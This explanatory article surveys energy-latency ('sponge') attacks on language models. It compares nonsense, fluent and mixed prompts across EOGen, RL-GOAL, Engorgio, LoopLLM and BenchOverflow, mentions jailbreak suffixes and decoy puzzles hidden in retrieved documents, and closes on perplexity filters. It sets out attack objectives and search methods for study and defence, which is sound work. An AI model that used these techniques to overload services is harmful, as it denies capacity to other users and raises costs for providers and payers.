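# Detecting adversarial inputs that combine nonsense and natural text in language models

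## How a prompt can make a language model waste energy and time

An energy-latency attack is an input designed to raise a language model's energy use or response time. Much of the literature calls it a sponge attack because it soaks up computing power. The attacker wants to keep the hardware busy, not to obtain a forbidden answer or steal a secret. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence, describes how a single malicious request can monopolise the graphics processors (GPUs) behind a service and slow it for everyone else. This is a form of denial of service, but it may need only a short piece of text, whereas the usual attack on a website needs a flood of traffic.

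An attacker who wants to waste the computing time of a language model, called the target model, can send it gibberish, ordinary prose, or gibberish inside ordinary prose. A filter that catches one of these can miss another. Why any of them works depends on what the target model spends its computing time on.

### Tokens, steps and the end of an answer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole common word, and sometimes a syllable or a single letter. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far, and adds one token to the answer. In the set-up used in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the answer ends when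 the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length cap. The models tested in *Crabs* (2024), a paper on automatically written attack prompts, had output caps of about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens.

Every extra token means another pass through the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field from March 2026, write the cost of an answer of T tokens as a sum over the steps:

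C(T) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

The individual terms tend to grow as well, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. A toy version makes the growth visible. Suppose that a step costs a fixed amount *a*, plus a small amount *b* for every token already on the page, and that the prompt has *n* tokens. Then

C(T) = aT + b(nT + T(T − 1)/2)

The first term grows in proportion to the answer's length. The *nT* term multiplies prompt length by answer length, so with a longer prompt, every later step takes more computation. The last term grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the answer roughly quadruples that term. The formula leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt. An attacker can therefore raise the total by increasing *n*, *T*, or both.

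### Two ways to push up the bill

The idea of deliberately making a model waste energy and time goes back to *Sponge Examples* (2020), in which Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues noticed that two inputs of the same size can make a neural network use very different amounts of energy. For language models, they traced most of the difference to token counts.

An attacker can increase the number of tokens a model must process without adding characters to the input. In slides for EuroS&P 2021, a European security conference, Shumailov and colleagues used the word "Athazagoraphobia", which splits into 4 tokens. With one typing error it splits into 7, because the tokenizer no longer finds the same long pieces. In a malicious version, every character becomes its own token, for a total of 16. All three versions have 16 characters, so a limit on characters would treat them alike, although the last gives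 the model four times as many tokens to process as the first.

A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-sequence token. If a prompt makes that token unlikely at each step, or asks for a task that has no early end, the model keeps writing. Output that runs far beyond what the task needs, often up to the length cap, is called over-generation. It seems to happen partly because repetition makes further repetition more likely. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which the probability of repeating a sentence rose almost every time the model repeated it, until it levelled off at a high value. They also review evidence that models fall back on verbatim repetition when they are very uncertain how to continue. That would fit what happens after a meaningless prompt, but the experiments studied uncertainty in general, not attacks.

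Measurements by Shumailov and colleagues roughly separate the two effects. They compared natural text, random strings and sponge examples, which they evolved by trying many candidates and keeping those that used the most energy or time. One model only had to label sentences as grammatical or not. At the largest input size, random strings took 1.86 times the GPU energy of natural text and sponge examples took 2.06 times, so randomness alone accounted for most of the increase. On an English-to-German translator, which has to write out its answer, random strings took 1.36 times the energy of natural text and sponge examples took 30.81 times. Most of the translator's extra energy went into producing output, because the search had found inputs that also made the translations long.

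### The size of the effect, and the Azure test

The main figures in *Sponge Examples* changed between versions. The June 2020 abstract gave an increase in energy use "by a factor of 10 to 200", while the revised abstract of May 2021 reports that both energy use and latency frequently rose by a factor of 30. The two versions used partly different input sizes and search effort, but one row of results appears in both. It covers a task in which the model works out what a pronoun refers to, at input size 15, on a simulated accelerator chip. In the first version, Shumailov and colleagues reported 14.48 millijoules for natural text and 2,152.67 for the best sponge examples, a ratio of almost 149. In the revision, they reported 510.84 and 2,454.89, a ratio of 4.81. The ratio fell because the energy figure for natural text rose by a factor of 35, while the figure for sponge examples rose by only about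 14%. Any figure of the form "N times slower" therefore depends on the baseline as much as on the attack.

The paper's best-known result comes from a test on Microsoft's Azure translator, a live commercial service whose architecture Shumailov and colleagues did not know. They sent it 50-character inputs and used only response time to decide which inputs to keep and recombine. Response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some inputs produced translations thousands of characters long, which again suggests that output length contributed to the delay. The test took about 200,000 paid, well-formed queries, sent one at a time, and the pattern held over four separate runs.

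The figure of 6,000 compares the maximum response time with a mean of 1 millisecond for natural text. The researchers suspected that Azure cached earlier translations, because inputs that had been slow to translate suddenly became fast. A cache that returned familiar text at once would also lower the mean for natural text and so inflate the ratio. The researchers could not measure energy use on Microsoft's machines, and only inferred that it rose by a factor in the thousands. The test does show that an outsider with an account could find very slow inputs by timing the answers. Limiting the number of requests per user would not have made those inputs faster to translate, because the attack increases the processing each request needs. The researchers told Microsoft, and with its help added sponge examples to the research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

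The translation models of 2020 were small compared with today's chat models, so the multiples measured for their energy use and running time do not apply to chat models. However, chat models also generate text in a loop that runs until an end token appears.

### Nonsense, fluent and mixed prompts

Sivaroopan and colleagues sort sponge attacks on language models into those that use meaningless text, those that use meaningful text, and those that combine the two. The examples below are invented and harmless. A real nonsense attack works because someone ran a long search for a string with the right effect on a particular model, so text that just looks odd usually won't have that effect.

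A **nonsense prompt** has no readable meaning. It can consist of random characters, as in "qv7 kzt# ploo88 wn", or of real words in a meaningless order, as in "lantern seven oblige carpet northward". Random characters split into many tokens, so they give the model more input to process, but they are easy to spot. A common English word is often a single token, so a string of such words adds little input processing and has to waste energy and time by making the answer longer. It also passes any check that covers only strange characters or misspellings. Manu and colleagues restricted their search to tokens that are English words, partly so that the prompts would look less synthetic.

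A **fluent attack prompt** uses ordinary language to ask for needlessly long work, such as "Describe every spoon in a kitchen drawer at length, then compare each spoon with each of the others." It is hard to detect because the wording is normal and a user might sincerely want the answer.

A **mixed prompt** joins a nonsense fragment to ordinary language: "Could you help me plan a lunch for six? Lantern seven oblige carpet northward. One guest is vegetarian." Most of this text is what a benign user would write. The usual statistical test for gibberish measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a short odd fragment in a long normal request can have little effect on the average. A judge that reads for meaning can also miss the fragment, because the rest of the prompt is a sensible request about lunch.

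Researchers do not always classify these prompts the same way. Sivaroopan and colleagues class prompts from EOGen, one of Manu and colleagues' attack methods, as mixed. Manu and colleagues describe them as short strings of English-like words that need not form a sentence, which would make them nonsense prompts built from real words under the definitions above. A detection score for "mixed" prompts therefore depends on which strings the testers used.

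### Who bears the cost, and what the attacker knows

When a prompt wastes computation, the provider loses capacity and pays for electricity and hardware, and other users wait longer or find the service down. Whoever pays per token also gets a larger bill. Zhang and colleagues list the March 2026 price of GPT-5.4, at its standard context length, as $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that rate, an answer of 300 tokens costs less than half a cent and one of 16,000 tokens costs 24 cents. An attacker with a paid account would bear that charge, so the payer is a victim mainly when the request runs on somebody else's account. This can happen when a company offers a free chatbot built on a paid model, or when an untrusted intermediary adds text to a user's innocent request. The survey also includes the case of a dishonest provider that makes its own model wordy to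 bill for more tokens.

An attack's strength depends on how much the attacker can see. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey that also covers image models and other kinds of deep learning, divides attacks that work through the input into white-box and black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can calculate which changes to an input make the model use more energy or time. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Shumailov and colleagues divide black-box attackers into two kinds. An interactive attacker can query the target freely and time it, as in the Azure test. A blind attacker can do neither and has to reuse inputs that worked on another model.

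Sponge examples evolved with full access to an English-to-German translator raised that model's GPU energy use about 41-fold. The same kind of input, sent blind to three other translators, raised their energy use by a factor of only 1.75 to 2.81.

Manu and colleagues assume an attacker with partial access, who sees only the model's outputs but has its tokenizer. This attacker can build prompts directly from tokens and count exactly how many tokens the model returns. The assumption is mild for open models, since the tokenizer comes with the download.

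### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by the model's output rather than by the type of prompt. They consider whether an over-long answer is still about the task and whether it is still moving toward an end. In **overthinking**, the answer stays on the task and the model can still stop normally, but it uses far more tokens than the task needs on redundant reasoning or unnecessary detail. In **unbounded drift**, the task and the normal stopping behaviour no longer control the output. The model loops, repeats itself or extends its own text until an outside limit cuts it off.

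An answer of 10,000 tokens could be either overthinking or drift, so length does not distinguish them. An answer may also begin as overthinking and turn into drift, in which case the survey classifies it by whatever mainly prolongs it. The survey states that its scheme is not a complete partition of all failures.

The two classifications only partly match. The survey classifies *Crabs*, whose prompts are fluent, as overthinking, and most methods that search for strings to suppress the end-of-sequence token as drift. Mixed prompts could plausibly cause either. A monitor that watches outputs instead of prompts can easily detect loops by looking for repetition, and then stop the model. But an overthought answer reads like a thorough one, so a monitor that cuts off overthinking will sometimes cut off a thorough answer that a user wanted.

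### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector reads a prompt and either flags it or lets it through. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

**Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). **Precision** is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks (90 of 135, or about 67%). The **false-alarm rate** is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because the same 45 mistakes affect both, but precision is calculated over all flagged prompts and the false-alarm rate over all benign ones.

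The **F1 score** combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 76.6 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector with very low precision scores poorly even if its recall is perfect. Sivaroopan and colleagues report their comparisons in F1.

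F1 depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 76.6 when 10% of prompts are attacks. If only one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the same detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts but also flags 4,995 innocent prompts. Its precision is then below 2%, and its F1 is about 3.5. A detector that flags every prompt, meanwhile, has an F1 of 66.7 on a test set that is half attacks. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of attacks, and the false-alarm rate is often more useful for a service with mostly honest users.

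## Attack experiments with nonsense, fluent and mixed prompts

The more computing time an attack wastes, the more it matters that a detector misses it. Manu and colleagues measured this waste for nonsense fragments used alone and at the end of ordinary instructions. Their models are small, and their set-up differs from a chat service in ways that affect the results. But the comparison shows fairly directly how ordinary text changes a fragment's effect, so it is the most useful starting point for judging mixed prompts.

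### How EOGen finds its prompts

EOGen, the simpler of Manu and colleagues' two attack methods, works by trial and error. Each candidate prompt is three to seven tokens long, and every token must be in an English word list. The program sends each candidate to the target model and scores the answer. It keeps the better candidates, splices pairs of them together, swaps in a few random words and repeats the process. A full run takes about 10,000 queries, compared with about 200,000 in the Azure test.

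The program scores a prompt by counting the tokens in the answer and subtracting a small penalty for each token in the prompt. If the model ends its answer before the length cap, the program also subtracts a larger penalty for each unused token. The highest score therefore goes to a very short prompt whose answer reaches the cap. The score doesn't reward prompts for making sense, and Manu and colleagues expect their prompts to be easier to detect than prompts optimised for fluency.

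Manu and colleagues attacked three small models with public weights: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model for writing code. Because a model picks each token partly at random, the same prompt can produce a short answer one time and a very long one the next. They therefore collected ten answers to each of the several hundred prompts they saved for each model. They capped every answer at four times the model's context window, the number of tokens the model can nominally handle at once. Phi-3's window is 4,096 tokens, so its cap was 16,384.

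The main measure is the Over-Generation Factor (OGF), the number of output tokens divided by the context window. An OGF of 1 means the answer was as long as the window, and an OGF of 4 means it reached the output cap. The table gives the mean OGF for each kind of prompt and, in brackets, the share of answers with an OGF of at least 2. The instructions come from WizardLM, a public collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions.

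| Prompt | Phi-3 | LLaMA-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGen fragment alone | 1.39 (25.2%) | 0.47 (4.5%) | 0.49 (7.7%) |
| Instruction followed by EOGen fragment | 0.74 (8.2%) | 0.58 (3.2%) | 0.59 (6.8%) |
| Instruction alone | 0.27 (1.0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.24 (1.2%) |
| Random words alone | 0.51 (5.2%) | 0.42 (4.6%) | 0.50 (5.8%) |
| Fluent request never to stop | 0.96 (9.4%) | 0.40 (2.1%) | 0.19 (0.9%) |

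A cap this high lets a model write far past its nominal limit. A service that cut off answers at one context window would reduce every OGF above 1 to 1, so the useful figure there is the share of answers that fill the window. On Phi-3, 52.1% of answers to EOGen fragments filled it, 25.3% of answers to the mixed prompts, and 4.0% of answers to the instructions.

### What the ordinary instruction changes

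Phi-3's answers averaged about 1,100 tokens for an instruction, 5,700 for a fragment and 3,000 for a mixed prompt containing both. Adding an instruction to the fragment therefore cut the average length by almost half, but the answers were still nearly three times as long as those to an instruction alone. On a single NVIDIA L40S GPU, the median answer took 9 seconds for an instruction, 24 seconds for a mixed prompt and 78 seconds for a fragment.

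The pattern was different on LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek-Coder, where the mixed prompts had a higher mean OGF than the fragments alone but produced fewer extreme answers. On LLaMA-2, the share of answers that filled the context window rose from 17.4% to 25.4% when the fragment followed an instruction, while the share that reached the cap fell from 0.7% to 0.1%. On DeepSeek-Coder, the share that filled the window rose from 13.3% to 23.7%, and the share that reached the cap fell from 1.6% to zero. A plausible explanation is that an instruction gives the model a subject, so fewer answers stop almost immediately and fewer continue to the cap. The latencies on LLaMA-2 are consistent with this. The fragments alone had a median of 17 seconds and a mean of 53, so a few very slow answers raised the mean, while the mixed prompts had a median of 33 seconds and a mean of 63.

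On all three models, average answers to the mixed prompts were 2.5 to 2.7 times as long as those to the instructions alone. This ratio is surprisingly steady, given how much the fragments varied in strength on their own. Manu and colleagues did not test the same instructions followed by random words, so it is unclear whether the search caused the increase. Almost any nonsense at the end of an instruction may keep these models writing.

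The mixed results may also understate what an attacker could do, because the program searched for fragments that worked alone, and Manu and colleagues attached them to instructions only afterwards. An attacker who ran the search with the instruction already in place might find more effective fragments.

One prompt in the experiment was a request for Phi-3's thoughts on open-source software, perhaps as a poem, followed by an EOGen fragment. Phi-3's answer rambled about the subject and later gave detailed instructions for a new essay, as if continuing a file of training exercises. It reached the cap of 16,384 tokens after 333 seconds. Because the answer began on topic, a check of its opening lines would have found little wrong. The fragment looked odder than "English words" suggests, because several of its pieces ran together without spaces.

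### Whether the search beats random words

Manu and colleagues write that EOGen produced more severe over-generation than every baseline on all three models. This is clearly true of the EOGen fragments alone on Phi-3, where a quarter of the answers to them were at least twice as long as the context window, compared with about one in twenty answers to random words.

The claim does not hold up on the other two models. On LLaMA-2, random words and EOGen reached the cap equally often (0.7% of answers each), and random words had a slightly larger share of answers with an OGF of at least 2. EOGen had a slightly higher mean and filled the window slightly more often. On DeepSeek-Coder, random words had a slightly higher mean, filled the window more often (16.3% against 13.3%) and reached the cap more often (1.8% against 1.6%). The random-word figures come from only 100 prompts, with 34 answers to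 each, so gaps this small could easily reverse with different prompts. It is safest to conclude that the search found little on these two models that random words do not already achieve.

Luck may be part of the reason, because the program scored each candidate on a single randomly sampled answer and archived prompts whose answer passed 8,192 tokens. Some prompts probably got into the archive because of one unusually long answer, so their average over ten fresh answers would be lower. DeepSeek-Coder's search also ended early for lack of computing time.

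In another experiment on LLaMA-2, Manu and colleagues let the search use almost the whole vocabulary, including odd characters and word fragments, instead of only a list of real words. Extreme answers became rarer, with the share that had an OGF of at least 2 falling from 4.5% to 2.8% and the share that reached the cap falling from 0.7% to 0.2%. But the mean OGF rose from 0.47 to 0.59, and the share that filled the window rose from 17.4% to 29.3%. Manu and colleagues concluded that the unrestricted attack was substantially weaker, but these results are mixed, and the comparison is uneven because the unrestricted search was also shorter. A filter that looks for strange characters would miss the word-list prompts, which still drew long answers.

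### Base models, chat models and RL-GOAL

LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B are base models, trained only to continue text. Chat models are trained further on conversations in which every answer ends with an end-of-sequence token. Without this training, a base model may follow an instruction with an answer, then another instruction and an answer to that. Long outputs from a base model therefore partly reflect its normal behaviour.

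Phi-3-mini was trained to follow instructions, but Manu and colleagues gave it bare text to continue. A chat service wraps each request in a chat template, which uses markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. None of the three EOGen tests reproduces the conditions of a chat service.

Manu and colleagues' other method, RL-GOAL, does include a chat model among its targets. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to write nonsense, rewarding it when its text drew a long answer from LLaMA-2-7B. The network adds up to 64 tokens after a short benign opening, so the prompt is technically mixed, although nonsense can make up most of it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, again with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

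| Target model | Mean OGF without the nonsense | Mean OGF with it | Answers with it that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 46.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.3% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0% |

This time the attack did better than random text. When Manu and colleagues replaced the trained network with one that chose tokens at random, the mean OGF on LLaMA-2-7B was 0.91, compared with 0.36 without a prefix and 2.04 with the trained network. About a third of the rise therefore comes from adding any nonsense. But only 3.4% of answers ran past twice the context window with random prefixes, compared with 3.1% without a prefix and 36.0% with the trained network. The method also worked on Phi-3, which it had not been trained on.

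LLaMA-2-13B-Chat largely resisted the attacks in the sense that almost no answer reached twice its context window. However, its average answer grew by a factor of 5.6, from 369 to 2,055 tokens, the same factor as for the base model LLaMA-2-7B, whose average answer grew from 1,477 to 8,342 tokens. The chat model's median latency only about doubled, from 6 to 14 seconds, while the base model's rose from 12 to 136 seconds. This suggests that the typical attack on the chat model had a modest effect and a minority had a much larger one. The two models differ in size as well as in training, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from chat training.

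### Gradient-based nonsense and the chat template

An attacker with the model's weights can replace trial and error with gradients, which show how changing each token in the prompt would alter the probability of a desired output. Geiping, Stein and colleagues did this in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (2024), using a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). According to Dong, Zhang and colleagues in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024), the attack aims to make the model begin its answer with 24 repetitions of a greeting, after which it tends to keep repeating. They object that the attack depends on this opening, which also reveals the attack.

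Their own attack, Engorgio, sets no particular output as its target. It looks for a prompt that minimises

Σ pᵢ(end) + λ Σ sᵢ

Here pᵢ(end) is the probability the model gives the end-of-sequence token at position *i*. The first sum runs over every position in the prompt and the answer because nobody can know in advance where the model would stop. The term sᵢ measures how improbable the next token is under the model. Keeping it low makes the model likely to produce the long continuation when given only the prompt. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims.

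Dong and colleagues tested 13 models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On the six base models, Engorgio prompts drove the total length to roughly 90% or more of the maximum, while normal queries reached 0 to 40%. On the seven models with further training, Engorgio beat the comparison prompts by up to a factor of 13. They also argue that the sponge examples of 2020 have little effect on current language models, which have a different architecture and tokenizers that handle misspellings better.

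The results look much weaker in a chat format. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran Engorgio on 12 chat models with their templates in place. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's average answer length rose only from 309 to 507 tokens, with a limit of 2,048. On most models, fewer than one in fifteen Engorgio prompts counted as a success. Li and colleagues found that the models often ignored the nonsense or refused to respond.

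Li and colleagues then removed the template and let two of the models continue the text, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Engorgio prompts now produced an average of 866 tokens on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and 74% of them succeeded. But ordinary requests also produced much longer answers, and on GLM-4-9B, 54% of them met the researchers' own criterion for a successful attack. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their version of Engorgio may not have been the strongest possible. The results for ordinary requests don't depend on that version, and they show that removing the template makes long answers common even without an attack. The EOGen figures are therefore weaker evidence about how a chat service would behave.

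### Loops in mixed prompts

LoopLLM attaches a short suffix to an ordinary request, which makes it a mixed prompt by design. The suffix begins as a few tokens repeated many times, and the search then changes individual tokens to make the model copy the pattern into its answer. Li and colleagues minimise

−(1/N) Σ log qᵢ

where N is the length of the answer and qᵢ is the combined probability, at position *i* of the answer, of all the tokens in the repeated pattern. Engorgio tries to keep the model from ending its answer, whereas LoopLLM tries to start a loop that leaves the end-of-sequence token very unlikely.

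The researchers chose this objective after a preliminary experiment on chat models. Adding more and more repeated text to the user's request hardly changed the model's uncertainty about its next token. Placing a few repetitions inside the model's answer reduced the uncertainty almost to zero, because the model then assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. A chat model therefore has to begin repeating text in its own answer before its uncertainty falls this way.

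With access to the weights, the attack raised the average answer length on Llama-3.1-8B from 353 tokens to 3,892, with a limit of 4,096. It was less reliable on some other models, succeeding for only 46% of prompts on StableLM-3B, 65% on Gemma-2-2B and 68% on Vicuna-7B. Li and colleagues also used a lenient criterion for success. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least three answers (more than 12.5%) reached the limit.

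They then optimised suffixes on two open Llama 3 models and sent them to commercial services, without access to those services' model weights. By the same count, 43% of the prompts succeeded on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with answers limited to 2,048 tokens. The average answer grew from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 and from 437 to 894 on Gemini. If the DeepSeek-V3 answers that did not reach the limit kept their normal length, about a third of its answers must have reached it. These results are the best evidence that a nonsense fragment inside an ordinary request can affect a large commercial model, but average length increased only two- to threefold, far less than when the attack has access to the weights.

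A blocklist of particular symbols would not help much against this attack, because random tokens from the vocabulary worked nearly as well as the researchers' chosen symbols when the repeated unit was a single token. Li and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever it wrote the same token too many times in a row. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of single-token loops from 93% to 14%, but that of five-token phrase loops only from 79% to 76%. Catching phrase loops requires a monitor that looks for longer repeated patterns.

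### Fluent prompts

The fluent prompts in *Crabs* come from a method called AutoDoS. Zhang and colleagues describe it as expanding a request into a tree of related questions, so that a full answer must cover a lot of material. The attacker only needs to be able to send prompts. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) cites a more than 250-fold increase in latency for AutoDoS and notes that it includes a component called the Length Trojan for getting past defences.

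The figure of 250 needs careful interpretation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that when an attack runs to the output limit, the multiple mostly reflects how that limit compares with the length of a normal answer. If a service caps output at 16,000 tokens, an answer that reaches the cap is 250 times as long as a normal answer of 64 tokens, but only about 53 times as long as one of 300, even though the prompt is equally effective in both cases. Halving the cap would also halve the multiple without making the model any better at stopping.

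Feiglin and colleagues at the security company DeepKeep tested prompts that need no optimisation. Their nine strategies included requests for a very large number of words or items, for "all" members of a huge category, for the full text of a long public-domain work, and for several layers of detail on every item in a list. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from descriptions of the strategies. They ran 100 prompts per strategy, four times each, on nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Sonnet, and limited each answer to 5,000 tokens. For comparison, they used 100 ordinary prompts from a public collection of conversations.

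All nine models wrote longer answers to the BenchOverflow prompts than to ordinary ones. Demands for an explicit, extreme length had the strongest effect. Both these and requests for output that splits into many tokens, such as unusual characters or numbers written out in words, often drove answers to the limit. Requests to continue forever had a less consistent effect, which fits two other results. Li and colleagues found that adding a request to answer endlessly raised Llama-3.1-8B's average answer length only from 353 to 619 tokens. In Manu and colleagues' tests, a request never to stop worked fairly well on Phi-3, better than the mixed prompts did, but it drew shorter answers from DeepSeek-Coder than ordinary instructions did. A chat model seems more likely to comply with a request for a large but definite quantity than with an instruction to go on without end.

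Refusals did not always keep answers short. GPT-5 refused only 10% of the demands for extreme length, while Qwen3-4B refused 82%, but for both models some of the refusals ran close to the length limit. This may be partly due to how the researchers counted refusals. They had GPT-5-mini label the answers, and their definition of a refusal included answers that only partly did the task, so a brief apology followed by thousands of tokens of partial work could count as one.

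As a simple defence, Feiglin and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to be concise. It shortened most models' answers to the attack prompts, but it could also make answers to honest users worse. On ordinary prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer fell from 647 tokens to 51, and the share of fully adequate answers from 93% to 55%. GPT-5 kept its quality but used only about 30% fewer tokens.

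The 5,000-token limit on answers restricted how large an effect the test could measure. GPT-5's answers to ordinary prompts already averaged 1,933 tokens, so no attack could make them more than about 2.6 times as long. Feiglin and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and several other models gave answers of nearly the same length when the same prompt was repeated. Some of that consistency may be because the answers kept reaching the limit.

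BenchOverflow is still a credible threat because its prompts work on commercial chat models, and an attacker can write them without access to the model's weights or tokenizer and without running a search. An attacker who wants to make such a model waste output tokens has better reason to write a fluent request than to use pure nonsense.

### Tokens, seconds and energy

The experiments use different measures, and they give the attacker different amounts of access:

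| Attack | Kind of prompt | What the attacker needs | Main measure of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGen (Manu and colleagues) | Nonsense, or mixed when attached to an instruction | Many queries, and the tokenizer | Tokens and seconds |
| RL-GOAL (Manu and colleagues) | Mostly nonsense | Many queries to one model for training | Tokens and seconds |
| Engorgio (Dong and colleagues) | Nonsense | The weights | Tokens |
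| LoopLLM (Li and colleagues) | Mixed | The weights of the target or of other open models | Tokens |
| AutoDoS (*Crabs*) | Fluent | Queries | Latency |
| BenchOverflow (Feiglin and colleagues) | Fluent | Queries | Tokens |

Li and colleagues measured energy separately from the attacks. They recorded the GPU's power use on four models while varying the length of either the input or the output from 1 to 1,024 tokens. Energy and time stayed nearly constant as the input grew, and rose almost in a straight line with the output. This supports using output length as a stand-in for energy, at least for a single request of that size. The computation needed to relate each new token to all the earlier ones matters more in very long answers, and the experiment stopped at 1,024 tokens, too early to measure how large it becomes at 16,000. If anything, extending the straight line would underestimate the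 energy used by the longest answers.

Multiples are even harder to compare than raw measures because researchers divide by different quantities. The survey of latency attacks gives the example of *ReasoningBomb*, an attack on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Its reported ratio of 286.7 is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. The attack used only six to seven times as many tokens as normal queries.

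### How far the results reach

Reasoning models give an attacker more opportunity to lengthen the output, since even an honest question can produce thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Chatter Attack* (2026) reports answers up to 31.5 times as long as normal from R1-7b, a small reasoning model, on school mathematics problems. The attack adds a prefix that makes the model write phrases of doubt, which lead it to keep reasoning. Feiglin and colleagues also cite *OverThink* (2025), in which the attacker hides decoy puzzles in documents that the model reads while answering somebody else's question. The reported slowdowns were 18-fold on one set of questions and 46-fold on another. Because the user is not the attacker in this case, a detector that checks only the user's words would miss the attack.

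GPT-5, released in August 2025, is among the newest models in these experiments, and the researchers identify none of the models they tested as a 2026 release. It is hard to guess whether newer models would do better or worse. Higher output limits would let one prompt waste more output, while better training in when to stop could make that waste less likely. Manu and colleagues tested no model with 30 billion or more parameters or a context window of 32,000 tokens or more, and they say that rate limits and filters on a commercial service could change their results.

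Zhang and colleagues find the same gaps across the field. Most of the evidence comes from a few open models, often with full access to the weights, and researchers rarely test the same attack on successive generations of models. The evidence on mixed prompts has further gaps. EOGen's mixed form was tested without a random-text control or a chat template. LoopLLM used a chat template, but its tests on commercial models had a limit of 2,048 tokens.

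## Perplexity tests and what happens when fluent text surrounds nonsense

A language model can calculate how probable each token in a prompt is, given the tokens before it. Nonsense is less predictable than ordinary prose, so a defender can run every prompt through a small model and flag the ones that the model predicts unusually badly.

Researchers developed these tests mainly against jailbreaks, prompts that push a model to break its safety rules. Many of the jailbreaks in their experiments end in a nonsense suffix from GCG, the gradient-based search that Geiping and colleagues used to make models repeat a greeting. The tests measure only a prompt's wording, so the results should also apply to energy-latency attacks with similar wording. However, an EOGen fragment is three to seven tokens long, compared with about 20 for a typical GCG suffix, and this difference matters for several of the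 methods.

### How a perplexity filter works

The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and its unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 60,000 has a surprise of about 11. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over all *t* tokens in the prompt:

PPL = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

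A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Dividing by *t* keeps long prompts from scoring higher just because they are long.

The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A defender can set the threshold by scoring a large sample of benign prompts and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed. A defender who also has examples of attacks can instead choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score. Either way, the sample needs to resemble the prompts the filter will see. If it consists of tidy English questions, the filter will flag many benign prompts of other kinds.

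The basic perplexity test still works very well on pure nonsense. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) studies secret queries that a model's owner can use to prove that a copy of the model is theirs. Some of these queries are nonsense strings made with a method based on GCG, and a thief would want to recognise them and refuse to answer. The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, to compute the perplexity of 128 such strings and of queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly. The thief's task is the same as a defender's, except that the nonsense here was not surrounded by ordinary text.

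A perplexity threshold chosen for one scoring model does not work for another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexity scores from different language models are not comparable and are hard to interpret. It proposes scoring short sequences of tokens with a lookup table instead of a neural network.

### Adding the length of the prompt

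Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran an early large test of perplexity-based detection. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all those they counted as real attacks scored above 200. They also scored about 175,000 benign prompts from seven collections. Most had low perplexity, but some scored ten times higher than the attacks.

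The best plain threshold was about 1,000, with an F2 score of 87.2 out of 100. F2 is a variant of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. At a threshold of 400, F2 fell to 83.3, although the filter caught essentially every machine-made attack. The scores imply roughly 270 false alarms among about 26,000 benign test prompts, which is only 1% of those prompts but about three false alarms for every four attacks caught.

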